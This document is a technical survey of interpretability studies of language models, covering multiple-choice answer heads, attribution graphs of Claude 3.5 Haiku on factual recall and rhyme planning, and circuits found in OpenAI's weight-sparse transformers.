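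The test with numbers provides little evidence about the hypothesis, because Chinchilla did badly on those prompts even without intervention. The researchers had also changed the prompt's format to keep each number a separate token. In a brief further check, the correct letter heads barely attended to the numbers.

The compression itself may explain part of this failure. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, cite the Chinchilla study as an example of this common technique, which they tested on small transformers trained to match brackets. With queries and keys reduced to four dimensions, the compressed model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket structures seen in training. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the compressed model often differed from it. The gap also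 appeared in larger models trained on computer code. Compressing an apparent induction head left 75% of predictions of repeated words unchanged in the programming language used for training, but as few as 61% in others. Three directions chosen from A-to-D prompts could likewise miss a direction that matters only for other labels, so Chinchilla's heads may represent list position more generally than the compressed version suggests.

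Lieberum and colleagues also described the correct letter heads as a short program that numbers the items, gets the number of the correct one, finds the matching position and copies the token at that position. They warned that the name "item number" wrongly suggests that the heads ignore what the labels are, and that the program leaves open what happens with labels such as 1, 2, C, D. They concluded that such code suits a rough account of a whole circuit, but that a detailed account of a head probably has to use the vectors and matrices.

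### Position and letter in other models

Later studies support the idea that models track the answer's place in the list. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests this directly. Suppose the right answer is first in one prompt, with labels A to D, and third in another, with labels Q, Z, R, X. If an analyst copies only the model's representation of the answer's place from the second prompt into the first, the model should answer "C", not "R". With features trained to fit this hypothesis, Gemma-2 gave the predicted letter 93% of the time, Llama-3.1 91% and Qwen-2.5 100%, in the best layer of each. The data had only about 100 examples, and the test used only questions that the model answered correctly. Because the method searches for features that fit the hypothesis, the results are stronger evidence that these models represent list position than that they use nothing else.

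The special status of A to D also appears in other models. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to the intermediate states of three open models. When the options had random letters, Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B at first favoured A, B, C or D, which weren't labels in the prompt, and switched abruptly to the right letters in a late layer. Olmo switched at layer 29, whereas with ordinary labels layer 24 already determined the answer. With the labels 1 to 4, Olmo never noticeably favoured A to D.

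Models seem to differ in how closely they tie position to letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) shuffled the letters but left the options in order. This substantially rearranged Qwen3-8B's representations of the labels, while Llama-3.2-3B's still depended mostly on the options' order. Chinchilla's mixture of position and letter may therefore not be typical.

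SVD also left the matching directions unlabeled. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) instead divided attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, into contributions from pairs of features. On a question about the end of World War II, some heads attended to the right option because a "correct answer" feature was active there. When the researchers suppressed that feature on the right option and added it to a wrong one, the model's answer changed.

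Such a feature can't be the whole explanation in every model. *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a LessWrong post, reports a test in which the options come before the question, so the model can't mark an option as correct while processing it. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct still answered 91.8% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 98.6% in the usual order, and nearly the same heads contributed directly to the answer. The analysis didn't identify what information those heads receive, so it could differ between the two formats.

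All these tests, like the Chinchilla study, used only multiple-choice questions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined an answer-selection head from Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad sample of text. None of the examples that activated the head most was a multiple-choice question. The head seemed to help the model repeat earlier material by identifying what the model was about to mention, such as the next speaker in a dialogue. Its queries and keys formed one continuous cloud, without separate clusters like those in Chinchilla. The heads belong to different models, but the contrast suggests that Chinchilla's tetrahedron may partly reflect prompts that always had four options.

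Luger and colleagues could not describe the answer-selection head precisely enough to test the description across the data, but they could describe part of another head's behaviour that precisely. The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and the last three digits, and this head appeared to attend from those digits back to the "1". When they tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head did this strongly only for years up to 1986.

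## Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku: reading one prompt at a time

In its greater-than study, Goodfire worked from an attribution graph for a single prompt. Researchers at Anthropic had developed such graphs for larger models and described the method in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Like ACDC, the method localizes automatically, but it returns features instead of heads and MLP layers. Many features respond to something a person can recognize, so the analyst starts with more clues about what each node does. The analyst still has to name the nodes, group them and test the resulting account by hand.

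### Building the graph

An attribution graph describes a substitute for the model, built with a cross-layer transcoder that the Anthropic researchers trained to reproduce the outputs of Haiku's MLP layers. The largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token on average. Its normalized reconstruction error was about 22%.

For each prompt, the researchers make two adjustments so that the substitute's output is identical to the model's. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct at each layer and position. Analysts can't interpret these nodes or trace anything back through them. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns at their values from the real run. The graph therefore shows what the attention heads carried from one token to another, but not why the heads attended to those tokens.

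With attention and the normalization factors frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight connecting the two on this prompt. The target's total input is the sum of its incoming edges, and the target becomes active if that sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for Austin gets 2.0 from a Texas feature (activation 4, weight 0.5), 1.2 from a feature for capitals and −0.2 from an error node. The total is 3.0, and the Texas feature accounts for two thirds of it.

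The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so an algorithm prunes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes, and the share of behaviour the graph explains falls by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which the analyst explores in an interactive viewer.

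### Naming and grouping features on the Dallas prompt

The introductory example is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". To reach this answer, the model might first work out that the state is Texas and then find its capital, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

The analyst names a feature by reading the passages in a large collection of text that activate it most strongly, and the tokens whose logits it raises most. The passages are usually more informative for features in early layers, and the tokens for features in late layers. Features in the middle layers are harder to name, and the analyst may also need to check which other features they connect to. Lindsey and colleagues then grouped features that seemed to play the same role on this prompt into supernodes.

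| Supernode | Evidence for the label |
|---|---|
| capital | Four features respond most to the exact word "capital". Others respond to the idea in several languages. |
| Texas | The features respond to various Texas-related contexts, but aren't specific to Dallas or Austin. |
| say a capital | One feature promotes many US state capitals. Another promotes seemingly unrelated tokens but is often active just before the name of a country's capital. |
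| say Austin | One feature responds to landmarks in central Texas, but the token it promotes most is "Austin". |

The last two rows show how much judgement this takes. From its passages alone, the analysts would have labelled the landmark feature "central Texas". They labelled it "say Austin" because that part of its behaviour mattered here, and on another prompt the same feature might belong in a different group. Ameisen and colleagues generally wanted the members of a supernode to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering features automatically, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. Later attempts used language models for this step.

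Labels can be wrong even when the analyst has good evidence. For two-digit addition, the researchers could run all 10,000 possible problems and plot when each feature was active. The plots showed that they had mislabelled many features when they relied on text examples alone. For example, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it detected one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. Similar mistakes would be harder to find for a concept like Texas, because nobody can list every relevant input.

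With the supernodes in place, the analyst traces the edges back from "Austin". The "say Austin" features and the output both receive input from "Texas" and "say a capital". The "Texas" features get most of their input from "Dallas" and some from "state", while "say a capital" depends on "capital". Another edge runs directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin". The analyst therefore hypothesizes that Haiku takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and also uses a direct shortcut.

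### Suppressing and swapping the features

The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the hypothesis in Haiku itself. They suppressed one supernode at a time by setting its features to −2 times their normal activation, and measured how the other supernodes and the output changed.

| Supernode suppressed | Effect on other supernodes | Most likely output |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Austin (98%) |
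| Dallas | "Texas" and "say Austin" fell to 0% of normal | Albany (34%), Sacramento (33%) |
| capital | "say a capital" and "say Austin" fell to 5% or less | Texas (66%) |
| state | smaller reductions | Austin (91%) |

Without "Dallas", Haiku still produced a state capital, but the wrong one. When "capital" was removed instead, its output was still related to Texas but no longer named the capital. Both results are expected from the graph if separate paths supply the state and the request for a capital. Suppressing either "Texas" or "say a capital" reduced "say Austin" to about a fifth of its normal level and the probability of "Austin" to 6% or less.

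Replacing the "Texas" features with features for another place tests the middle step more directly. If the answer depends on the "Texas" features, the model should then name a different capital. The researchers ran similar prompts about other cities and collected the features for the places containing those cities. They then activated these features on the Dallas prompt while suppressing the "Texas" features.

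| City in the other prompt | Features inserted | Strength | Top output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

All five swaps produced the predicted capital. The three places that aren't US states needed four times the strength, which suggests their features fit less naturally into this circuit. The swaps are better evidence than the suppression tests because a damaged model can fail in many ways but is unlikely to produce five specific right answers by accident.

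Some of the other measurements are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers hold the altered activations in place up to a chosen layer, so any direct effect before that layer has to match the graph, and a drop in a nearby supernode may not confirm anything. Lindsey and colleagues point this out and rely most on changes in the model's output. They also fixed their labels and groupings before running the interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

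There is less evidence for the shortcut than for the two-step route. "Dallas" remained active during the swaps, so the shortcut must have been too weak to keep "Austin" as the answer. But none of these interventions blocked the shortcut while leaving "Texas" intact, so they don't show how much the shortcut normally contributes. A similar graph for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, also contained both routes, according to the later multi-laboratory review by Lindsey and colleagues.

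### Planning in rhymed verse

The harder investigation began with a request for a rhyming couplet and the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku, choosing the most likely token at each step, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then finding a last word that fitted. It could instead have planned the line by selecting a candidate last word first and writing towards it.

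The graph for "rabbit" supported the opposite conclusion. Features at the end of the first line represented its final sound and activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline token, before the second line began. These word features in turn promoted "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line.

The features at the newline were ordinary word features, the kind that activate when the model reads "rabbit" in a text. Their top examples did not show that they represented plans, and they might have been active simply because rabbits are associated with carrots. To establish planning, the researchers had to show that these features determined the last word and influenced the words leading up to it.

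They tested the last word by keeping the text up to "starving" and changing features only at the newline.

| Change at the newline | Most likely endings |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit (81%), habit (19%) |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit (95%) |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit", insert "green" | green (17%) |
| Suppress the rhyme sound | jaguar (35%), cobra (21%) |
| Suppress the rhyme sound, insert an "ee" sound | chimpanzee (42%), flea (10%) |

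Suppressing "rabbit" made the model use its other candidate, so both had been available. The intervention with "green" had an effect only at the newline.

To study the words in between, the researchers computed a second graph, for the word "like". The same "rabbit" features appeared in it and promoted features that are active before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" after "His hunger was", the model continued with "a powerful habit" instead of a comparison. They then had Haiku rewrite the whole line 500 times per experiment. Without any intervention, the line ended in "habit" in 34% of samples, "it" in 34% and "rabbit" in 22%. With "rabbit" and "habit" suppressed and "green" inserted, 73% of lines ended in "green", and the example lines led up to that word.

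This is good evidence that Haiku planned ahead in this couplet, but how often it plans is less clear. Inserting the features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems made the line end with that word in 70% of cases, which shows only that such features can control a line when a researcher inserts them. The team found planned-word features in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may have improvised.

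### What other models do with couplets

Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments because Haiku's weights are private, so the follow-ups used open models. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features without imitating an MLP layer's computation. They counted a feature as a plan only if it promoted a later word and suppressing it changed the next token, changed at least one word leading up to that later word, and removed the later word from the output.

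No feature in the couplet passed the test for planning. The features promoting "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write "habit", and they seemed to combine cues about sound with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". The same model did plan on some programming tasks. When writing code to sort pairs by their second element, it wrote a comma partly because of a feature for the "1" that it would need several tokens later. When that feature was suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test.

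*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. One test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must produce "an" because "accountant" comes next. The 14-billion-parameter model usually succeeded, and suppressing its features for the coming noun made it worse at producing "an". On couplets, the larger models represented the required rhyme at the end of the first line but did little planning when they began the second. Features for "near the end of a line" then caused the model to attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme.

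When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. The words before the rhyme also changed, but with the new rhyme features active, the model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the altered ones. A minority of graphs contained features for a specific upcoming word, mostly in short phrases such as "in the night".

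Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more favourable conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model from one rhyme to another without using any features. They took the difference between the model's average activations on first lines with each rhyme, then added 1.5 times that difference at one token. Steering at the last word of the first line worked on all the models, though less well on those that rhymed worst.

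That result alone doesn't establish planning. An improvising model would also look up the sound of the first line's last word when it reached the rhyme, so changing that sound early would change its answer too. In a more informative test, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to complete what was left. For instance, they could test whether a model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" still produced a word that rhymes with "brick". All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at similar rates.

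The two studies may disagree partly because their tests differed. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt, where it could still supply its own rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed it, so only the wording of the second line could favour one ending, which would make a weak preference easier to detect. The studies also steered the models differently.

They agree better on the mechanism. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that read from the first line's last word and newline throughout the second line but influenced the output mainly near the end of that line. In four couplets, patching these two heads alone reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect. As in the Qwen-3 circuit, this looks more like a stored rhyme that the model uses late in the line than a word that organizes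 the whole line.

The follow-ups therefore support the broader claim that models store rhyme information early and that this information affects some words before the rhyme. The evidence for the stronger claim, that a model selects a particular word before starting the line and builds the line around it, still comes mainly from Haiku. Future tests will also have to distinguish information the model uses from information that is merely present. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) counts a site as causally active only if replacing its activations substantially redirects the output to another rhyme.

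### Prompts where attention does the main work

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One common reason for failure was the frozen attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph contains an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output and little else of interest. It doesn't show why the model attended to that name, so it misses the induction mechanism entirely. Elhage and colleagues had explained this mechanism in a two-layer model using older methods, so Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs could be seen as a step backwards here.

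Kamath and colleagues later added the missing part by dividing attention scores among pairs of features, as they did for multiple-choice questions. If $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the features at the query and key positions, with activations $a_i$ and $b_j$, a head's score is

$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\,f_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,g_j+\text{terms for biases and errors},$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. An analyst can list the pairs of features that contribute most. The method also records how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

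On the Sally prompt, this revealed both stages. At the first "Sally", some heads match a first name with the title before it and record that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys of the relevant heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and produced common names for aunts.

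Including attention can also overturn the analyst's first guess. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected it to work out the right colour and compare that with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did. In both cases, the important edges came from fairly generic features at "banana", but different sets of heads carried them. One set attended when the colour and the object matched, and the other when they didn't. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph that added all heads together would have hidden this difference.

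The same technique has since helped with verse. Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research series, describes a "fuzzy poetry induction head" that attends from the end of "gleam" back to the newline after "dream". This head matches the vowel sound at the end of a line, whereas an ordinary induction head matches identical tokens.

These extended graphs have their own drawbacks. To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoder with sparse autoencoders at every layer, so effects through the MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. The method also doesn't automatically show why a head gave other tokens little attention, even though attention to one token reduces attention to the rest. Other groups are working on the same problem. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs with attention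 nodes for the open model Qwen3-1.7B, using a method from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the shared query-key space into a few interpretable parts.

### Missing, inactive and split features

Error nodes can block an investigation completely. Ameisen and colleagues built a graph for a malware request disguised with scrambled letters and capitals. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder had probably been trained on little text like this. Adding attention to the graphs didn't solve the problem. On the multiple-choice question about World War II, error nodes kept Kamath and colleagues from fully tracing how Haiku had computed the "correct answer" feature.

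Inactive features cause a different problem, because the graph leaves them out by default. When someone asks about a well-known person, features for known names suppress a group of "can't answer" features, and the model answers. This suppression is essential to the explanation, but the graph shows neither the suppressed features nor the edges to them. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", focusing on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. This works when the analyst already suspects which prompts to contrast, but the researchers had no general way to find the features that mattered among tens of millions of inactive ones.

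The transcoder also splits concepts more finely than an analyst may want. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a single "say during" feature. No feature was active on all twelve. Analysts work around this by grouping the pieces by hand into supernodes, but different pieces may be active on the next prompt, which makes it hard to tell whether the model is using the same mechanism. Larger transcoders reduce the errors by reconstructing more of the model, but their features also tended to be narrower. The researchers suggest that newer sparse autoencoders, which learn features at several levels of generality, might avoid this trade-off.

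### How closely the graph matches the model

Matching the model's output on one prompt doesn't guarantee matching its mechanism. For example, when a smaller model was given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed a chain of Copenhagen features activating one another, with Denmark features also contributing. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. Its graph is much easier to read, but it misrepresents the mechanism if the original model builds up the answer layer by layer.

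Ameisen and colleagues measured this gap by making the same change in the substitute model and in the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Estimates of how strongly one feature influences another were more reliable for ranking pairs of features, and had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. An analyst can therefore trust a single short link more than a long chain, and can place the most trust in links confirmed by intervening on the original model.

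## Weight-sparse transformers: manual analysis when the circuit is made small

The attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku describe a substitute for the model, whereas Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the model itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models with most weights fixed at zero, so that the circuit for a simple task has few parts and an analyst can read individual neurons and weights. Their study shows how much an analyst still has to explain after localization has narrowed the circuit to about a dozen nodes.

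### Training and pruning

In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, a neuron connects to thousands of others. Gao and colleagues trained models with an architecture close to GPT-2's on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, which left about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from only a few residual channels (single numbers in the residual stream), so the model has less room to spread one concept across many channels.

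The nodes are much smaller than ACDC's. Each is one neuron, one number in an attention head's query, key or value, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a single nonzero weight.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, a pruning algorithm learned which nodes to keep by minimizing a combination of task loss and the number of nodes kept. It fixed every removed node at its average activation over the training data. The standard target was a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The algorithm keeps the same nodes on every prompt, so the circuit covers a whole task, unlike an attribution graph. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicted Python text equally well.

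### Closing a string with the right quote mark

A Python string must close with the same type of quote that opened it, single or double. Given `print("Circuits`, the model should continue with `")` and not `')`. The complete circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

| Part | What it represents | What uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Residual channel 207 | the token contains a double quote | neuron 863 |
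| Residual channel 205 | the token contains a single quote | neuron 2790 |
| Neuron 863, layer 0 | double-quote detector | channels 985 and 460 |
| Neuron 2790, layer 0 | single-quote detector | channels 985 and 460 |
| Residual channel 985 | positive for either quote | the head's key |
| Residual channel 460 | positive for a double quote, negative for a single one | the head's value |
| Query of head 82, layer 10 | the same positive number at every token | multiplied by the key |
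| Key of head 82 | "a string opened here" | sets where the head attends |
| Value of head 82 | the type of quote | copied to the last token |
| Residual channel 83 | the type of the open string | the scores of `")` and `')` |

The table has ten rows because writing to a channel and reading from it count as separate nodes, so channels 985 and 460 each count twice.

The two neurons send their information through two channels with different jobs. If $d$ and $s$ are the activations of the double-quote and single-quote neurons, then, leaving out the exact weights,

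$$\text{channel 985}\approx d+s,\qquad \text{channel 460}\approx d-s.$$

The sum is large wherever a string opens with either quote, so head 82 can use it to locate the opening quote. The difference has opposite signs for the two quotes, so its sign determines which one the model outputs. At the end of `print("Circuits`, head 82 attends back to `("` and copies the positive value from there into channel 83, which raises the score of `")`.

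Gao and colleagues tested whether the circuit was sufficient by fixing every node outside it at its average value, and the model still did the task almost perfectly. To test whether the circuit was necessary, they ablated its nodes and left the rest of the model intact. Performance collapsed, so no backup components took over, unlike in the IOI circuit.

Neither test checks the descriptions in the table, so the researchers used activation patching for those. They also tested the claim that the query is constant by setting it to a fixed number throughout the training data. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. The constant therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the query's effect on the loss.

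The descriptions are less reliable outside the task. Across the training data, channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. But Gao and colleagues selected this example, and they report that other nodes have less consistent meanings. The circuit also uses only 9 of the 41 edges connected to the two neurons and the head's key and value.

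Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied what individual weights do across ordinary Python code. For each weight, a language model proposed short rules for when it matters, such as "the current token is a digit". The researchers then removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and accepted the rule if this preserved at least 75% of the weight's effect and the opposite rule preserved at most 25%. About 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from one of OpenAI's sparse models passed reliably on new text, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small dense model.

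The quote circuit illustrates why a rule might fail to describe a weight. One of its weights stops the model from closing a string too early. No rule based on the current token alone could describe this weight, because the same quote mark can open or close a string. The best such rule scored −0.98, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When rules could also refer to the eight preceding tokens, the score rose to 0.83. The 15% figure is therefore a lower bound that depends on the kinds of rules allowed. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

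### Counting brackets by averaging

The second circuit decides whether a list of numbers should end with `]` or, if it is nested inside another list, with `]]`. It has three steps:

1. The token `[` activates three residual channels, which head 125 in layer 2 adds together into one value, an open-bracket detector.
2. The head's query is almost zero and its keys are constant, so it attends equally to all the tokens so far. It writes the average of the detector to residual channel 1249, which serves as the nesting depth.
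3. Head 80 in layer 4 uses this depth as its query and turns it into a yes-or-no answer. If the depth is high enough, the head writes to channel 1079, which promotes `]]`.

The third step works because head 80 has an attention sink, a fixed score that competes with the tokens for attention but adds nothing to the output. If $q$ is the query, $k_j$ the key at token $j$ and $s$ the sink's score, the share of attention left for real tokens is

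$$\frac{\sum_j e^{qk_j}}{e^{s}+\sum_j e^{qk_j}}.$$

This share is near 0 when the products $qk_j$ are well below $s$, as in flat lists, and near 1 when they are well above $s$, as in nested lists.

The weakness is in the second step. Attention can average but not add up, as an attendee's notes on a talk by Gao explain, so the depth depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of brackets. If $b_j$ is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, the depth after $n$ tokens is proportional to

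$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} b_j.$$

Suppose the model outputs `]]` when this average exceeds 0.08 (the numbers here are invented). A nested list with two open brackets in 20 tokens gives 0.10, and a flat list with one gives 0.05, so the model closes both correctly. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05 and the model would wrongly output `]`. If a stray bracket comes before the flat list, making two open brackets in 24 tokens, the average rises to 0.083 and the model would wrongly output `]]`.

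### Predicting the model's errors

Gao and colleagues tried both attacks. For the first, they put a code comment containing an unmatched bracket, "# Don't get distracted: [", above a flat list, and the model closed the list with `]]`. For the second, they lengthened nested lists to dozens of elements. The unpruned model became less likely to output the correct `]]` and eventually gave `]` a higher probability. Its errors closely tracked the activation of channel 1249, which shrank as the list grew.

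Errors are a useful test because rival explanations usually agree on the prompts where the model is right. Here, the two attacks together separate three ways of choosing the brackets:

| Method | Stray bracket in a comment | Very long nested list |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the structure of the code | right | right |
| Count the open brackets | wrong | right |
| Average over the context | wrong | wrong |
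| What the model did | wrong | wrong |

The model's failure on long lists rules out counting, which the comment alone would not have done. The change in channel 1249 connects this failure to the proposed mechanism, which matters because a model might also do badly on long lists if it saw few of them in training. The prediction is also more specific than the one Wang and colleagues tested with a second "Mary", because it ties the errors to the length of the text and the activation of one channel.

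The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack doesn't depend on a quirk of sparse models. The result is weaker evidence that the dense models use the same circuit, because any mechanism that averages over the context would fail in the same way, and nobody has traced channel 1249's counterpart in the dense models.

### Small circuits that predict the wrong behaviour

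A test on new prompts can also show that a neat explanation is wrong. Drori (2026, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*) trained sparse models on simple English stories and repeated the pruning. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks, but the advantage was weaker on a third. The circuits looked interpretable, but some did not match what the model was doing.

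The clearest case is a simplified IOI task, in which the model has to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by detecting the first name's gender, or by detecting the second's and choosing the opposite pronoun. The full model was right 89% of the time on these prompts and 81% when the genders matched, so it can't have relied on the second method. But Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong when the genders matched. An analyst who explained one of these circuits would have described a method that the model doesn't use.

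Other checks revealed more problems:

- Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model should continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing the right pronoun.
- In one pronoun circuit, a head attended equally to every token, although in the full model it attends strongly to the name.
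- One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original.

One cause is that the algorithm searches very many combinations and can remove nodes whose effects happen to cancel. Another is normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the output. With most nodes gone, the stream is smaller, so normalization amplifies the few remaining signals. When Drori prevented this by fixing the scale at its original value, the circuits became larger, but they generalized better in only one of the two models tested.

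These findings don't directly refute OpenAI's circuits. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that replacing them with their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, would have been more faithful. Drori also did not examine the quote or bracket circuits. The bracket account predicted errors in the full model, a test that many of Drori's circuits failed. The quote account has no comparable result on unusual inputs and depends more on the ablations.

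Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter standard. Under it, an analyst must be able to swap any two activations that the explanation treats as equivalent, and to replace irrelevant nodes with values from random inputs instead of averages. The circuits met the first requirement on only some tasks, and in early experiments the second was much harder to meet than the test with averages.

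### The manual work that remained

Gao and colleagues explained three circuits, each of which took roughly a researcher-day despite its small size. The pruning algorithm had left in nodes that hardly mattered, so they removed these by hand. They then worked out what each remaining node represented and tested the descriptions.

The researchers had to simplify the bracket circuit further. Layer 3 also wrote to channel 1249 and seemed to amplify layer 2's signal. To check that layer 3 added nothing new, they replaced its contribution with a scaled copy of layer 2's. This raised the loss over the training data by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they removed the contribution. They concluded that layer 3 was redundant, left it out and strengthened layer 2's signal to compensate. They warn that using such rescaling freely can hide real complexity. The simplified account also omits 11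 attention channels and 48 neurons.

A third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string, which determines whether `.add` or `+=` should follow it. At the definition, one head copies the variable's name to the token `set()` or `""`. When the name appears again, a later head uses the name to find that token and copies the type from it. Gao and colleagues present this as a partial explanation and give only a rough diagram.

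| Task | Parts in the explanation | Edges linking them to the whole model | How sure the researchers were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 1 query-key pair, 1 value | 41 | confident |
| Bracket depth | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for omitted parts | reasonably confident |
| Type of a variable | 4 query-key pairs, 3 values | 100 | believed it, from inspecting the circuit |

The number of edges matters because the researchers hope that analysts will eventually find circuits by following the weights, without choosing a task first. They thought this was possible for the quote circuit but difficult for the other two. All three were chosen because they looked simple, so the circuits for the remaining 17 tasks may well be harder to explain.

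### What is lost by changing the model

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

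Removing weights after training takes less compute than training a sparse model, but doesn't seem to give the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned trained image-recognition transformers. With 70% and 90% of the weights removed, circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, roughly what deleting weights at random would achieve. The circuits did not take up a smaller share of the remaining weights.

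The larger problem is that an explanation of a sparse model may not apply to a dense one. According to the notes on Gao's talk, sparse and dense models' losses on individual tokens have a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.94 for two dense models trained from different random starting points. But the same tokens can be hard to predict for models that use different mechanisms, as with the two versions of the toy induction circuit on their training prompts.

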